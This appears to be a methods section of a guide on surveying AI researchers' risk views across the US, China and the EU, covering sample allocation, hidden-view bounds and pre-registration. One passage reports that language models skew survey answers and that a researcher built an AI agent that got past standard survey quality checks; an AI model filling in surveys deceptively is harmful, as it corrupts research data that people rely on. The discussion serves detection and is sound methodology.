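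The team could ask about government surveillance with a second crosswise question, but the two answers together would protect people much less. If 35% of researchers hold both critical views and nobody holds only one, someone who answers "different" twice has an 83% chance of being a critic, compared with 62% for someone who answers "different" to a single question. Splitting the sample so that each person answers only one question would raise the standard error of each estimate to about 8 percentage points.

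All three places should get the same list. The team could safely ask Americans about their own army, but the extra question might affect how they answer later ones.

### Dividing 300 people among modules

ESPAI kept its questionnaire short by giving each respondent only some of the questions and assigning more people to the more important ones. Each person forecast only four of 39 AI milestones, which still gave about 250 answers per milestone. With 300 respondents per place, a team can include only two optional modules, each answered by a random half of the respondents.

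| Module | People per place | Standard error in one place | Smallest detectable gap between two places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 300 | 2.9 points | 11 points |
| Average of the four worry items, scale of 1–5 | 300 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Crosswise question, with an anchor to detect careless answers | 300 | 5.7 points | 23 points |
| Forecast of the worst AI accident, scale of 0–10, with three vignettes | 150 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
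| Written probe: "Which kinds of harm did you think of?" | 150 | 4.1 points | 16 points |
| Direct questions, company and government staff only | about 70 | 6.0 points | 24 points |

The last row assumes that 23% of respondents work outside universities, as in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. The design would therefore provide little evidence on whether American and Chinese company researchers disagree. A team that cares most about that question should recruit 300 company researchers per country and leave out academics.

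### Machine-written answers

Some respondents will ask a chatbot to fill in the form, which can distort the results. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models ESPAI's extinction question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers in ESPAI. Since 47% of those researchers answered 10% or more, their median would rise from 5% to 10% if a random 6% of them pasted in a chatbot's answer of 10%. A country where more researchers do this could therefore look twice as worried as one where fewer do. Models from Chinese developers also gave somewhat higher figures than models from American developers, though Kauk tested only an English prompt.

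It is uncertain whether the survey could detect responses completed by AI. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that got past the standard quality checks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a more encouraging test, in which a checker from the recruitment company Prolific caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. However, Prolific's own staff ran the test, which covered five AI tools. A checker that logs typing or mouse movements would also break the promise to collect as little data as possible.

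The team can ask people not to use a chatbot, then ask at the end whether they did, and pay them the same either way. The written probe can also help detect chatbot use, because 18% of the explanations in Kauk's study mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, which few people would do when describing the harms they had pictured. An unusually large number of answers at exactly 10% is weaker evidence of chatbot use, since people also like round numbers.

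### How much hiding would erase the gap

Suppose the survey finds that 42% of researchers in the United States and 30% in China are very or extremely worried about AI systems acting against their operators. The standard error of the 12-point gap is 3.9 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large.

To see whether hiding could, let *h* be the share of worried researchers in a country who deny being worried, and assume that nobody pretends to be worried. Then

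reported share = true share × (1 − *h*)

If nobody in the United States hides their worry, the gap disappears when the true Chinese share is also 42%. This requires 0.30 = 0.42 × (1 − *h*), so

*h* = 1 − 0.30 / 0.42 = 29%

If 10% of worried Americans also hid their view, 36% of worried researchers in China would have to hide theirs to explain the gap. The gap would also disappear if nobody in China hid their view but 17% of unworried Americans claimed to be worried, perhaps because their company's leaders are. The same would happen if 15% of worried researchers in China hid their view and 10% of unworried Americans claimed to be worried.

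Much less hiding would make the result inconclusive. If just under 12% of worried researchers in China hid their view, the gap would shrink to about 8 points and no longer be statistically significant.

We can judge how plausible 29% is by comparing the 12-point bias it implies with the biases found in pooled list experiments. Blair and colleagues published intervals that should contain the middle half of the biases in future studies. For criticism of authoritarian regimes, the interval runs from no bias to 16 points of under-reporting. Treating these intervals as normal curves gives a rough probability that the bias would be at least 12 points.

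| Earlier list experiments | Average under-reporting | Chance of at least 12 points |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism of authoritarian regimes (13 studies) | 8 points | about 37% |
| All topics where researchers expected under-reporting (196) | 4 points | about 23% |
| Religious prejudice (12) | 1 point | about 2% |

The row that applies depends on the question. A gap in worry about governments monitoring citizens belongs in the first row, so the survey could not establish a real difference of opinion. A gap in worry about AI acting against its operators is probably closer to the lower rows, because Chinese officials have voiced that worry themselves. If so, the gap is more likely than not real, though probably not exactly 12 points.

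There is also some evidence of a true difference. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people familiar with Chinese AI research described widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. A Chinese professor said that companies there "just want to use AI to make some money". The study chose interviewees for variety and warns that its international data are limited. But several European interviewees, mainly from Germany and Britain, reported similar scepticism. If the EU figure is also about 30%, fear of the Chinese state is a less convincing explanation for the Chinese figure.

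Repeating the worry question in the crosswise format would not reliably show whether bias explains the gap. The difference between the crosswise and direct estimates would have a standard error of about 6 points, so the team could reliably detect only a bias of about 18 points or more, which is 1.5 times the bias that would erase the gap.

### Reporting a range

A single gap of 12 points assumes that nobody hides anything. The team can instead state the most hiding it considers plausible and publish every gap consistent with that limit. Econometricians call this partial identification. Let *p* be the reported share, *a* the share of worried people who deny it and *b* the share of other people who falsely claim to be worried. Then

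true share = (*p* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

The team might assume that up to 25% of worried researchers in China, and up to 10% in the United States, hide their view. In the pooled studies, people under-reported their criticism of authoritarian regimes by 8 percentage points on average. If 30% of researchers in China reported being worried, a bias of that size would put the true share at 38%, so about 21% of worried researchers would be hiding their view. The 25% limit is therefore cautious, because a question about AI risk is probably less sensitive than one about the regime.

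| Assumption | True share, United States | True share, China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers honestly | 42% | 30% | 12 points |
| Up to 10% hide in the US and 25% in China | 42–47% | 30–40% | 2 to 17 points |
| The same, and up to 5% of unworried people in both countries exaggerate | 39–47% | 26–40% | −1 to 20 points |

The range is narrower when the team can rule out exaggeration. *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) proves a similar result for more complicated models, in which bounds are tighter if people misreport in only one direction. The team can rule out exaggeration more easily in China than at an American company whose leaders warn of catastrophe.

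Chance error widens the range further. For the second row, the 95% limits run from −7 to 25 points. An accurate headline would be "42% of researchers in the US and 30% in China said they were very worried, but the true US figure could be anywhere from 7 points lower than China's to 25 points higher". Under the rule in the stage table, the team would not claim a difference. To do so, it would need a reported gap of about 20 points, such as 50% against 30%.

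### What to register in advance

The team should fix its plan before it applies for Chinese approval, since every later change needs a new application. Grace and colleagues registered both their survey and their analysis. For a comparison between countries, the plan should cover:

- **The items.** The exact wording in both languages, the order, the response options, and the one comparison that counts as the main result. If the team tests all three pairs of places equally and corrects for that, the smallest detectable gap rises from 11 to 13 points.
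- **The limits on hiding.** The 25% and 10% above, with reasons. A team that chose them after seeing the data could make almost any gap vanish or survive.
- **The thresholds for comparability.** Two places count as comparable on a question if the shares who had the wrong harm in mind differ by less than 15 points. In the example of a word that some people read as loss of control and others as hacking, a 15-point difference in reading would shift the answers by 4.5 points, about one standard error of a gap. For the average of the four worry items, the threshold is the fall in model fit that the team's own simulations identify as too large.
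- **The fallback.** If the four-item average fails its test, the team compares the items one at a time. If a single item fails because people read it differently, the team publishes each country's figure and says that they are not comparable.
- **The exclusions.** Which answers count as careless or machine-written, how the team will weight the rest, and when it will stop sending invitations.

A public plan stating that up to a quarter of the worried researchers in China may be hiding their view could affect the answers of anyone who found it and cause trouble for the Chinese partner. The Open Science Framework, a common registry, lets researchers keep a registration private for a few years. The partner should still read the plan and agree to it, because it will eventually become public.

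### Ten checks for a published survey

A reader can apply most of these checks with only the paper and its appendix. Failing any of the first three is reason enough to set a country comparison aside, while failing the others mostly makes the comparison less certain.

The hiding calculation can also make a result more convincing. In the 2022 Ipsos poll, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI. If lying alone explained that gap, about two-thirds of the Chinese respondents who did not hold that view would have had to claim it, which is far more than any of the pooled evidence suggests. Differences in the samples or in how people use answer scales are stronger reasons to doubt the result.

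| Check | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| 1. How many people answered in each country? | Fewer than about 100. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* had 17 experts from Asia, so a share near 50% would have a standard error of 12 points. |
| 2. What puts a person in a country? | The survey uses place of birth or study to describe opinion in a country today, or merges China into "Asia". |
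| 3. Are the two groups the same kind of people? | It compares students with professors, or researchers with the public. |
| 4. How many of those invited replied in each country? | It gives only one worldwide response rate. |
| 5. What exactly did people read? | The paper paraphrases the questions, or leaves out the translated versions. |
| 6. Did everyone answer the same question at the same time? | The figures come from different surveys, formats or years. |
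| 7. Could respondents safely criticise a government or employer? | The survey asked directly and kept names or payment details with the answers, or it used a list experiment without a placebo list. |
| 8. If the result is an average of several questions, do they work alike in each country? | There is no invariance test, and the paper hides the gaps on individual questions. |
| 9. How much hiding would erase the gap? Divide the lower share by the higher and subtract the result from 1. | The answer is below about 30% on a topic sensitive to the state, and the paper still calls the gap a difference in beliefs. |
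| 10. Did the team register its main comparison? | There is no registration, or the headline rests on a question that the plan treats as secondary. |
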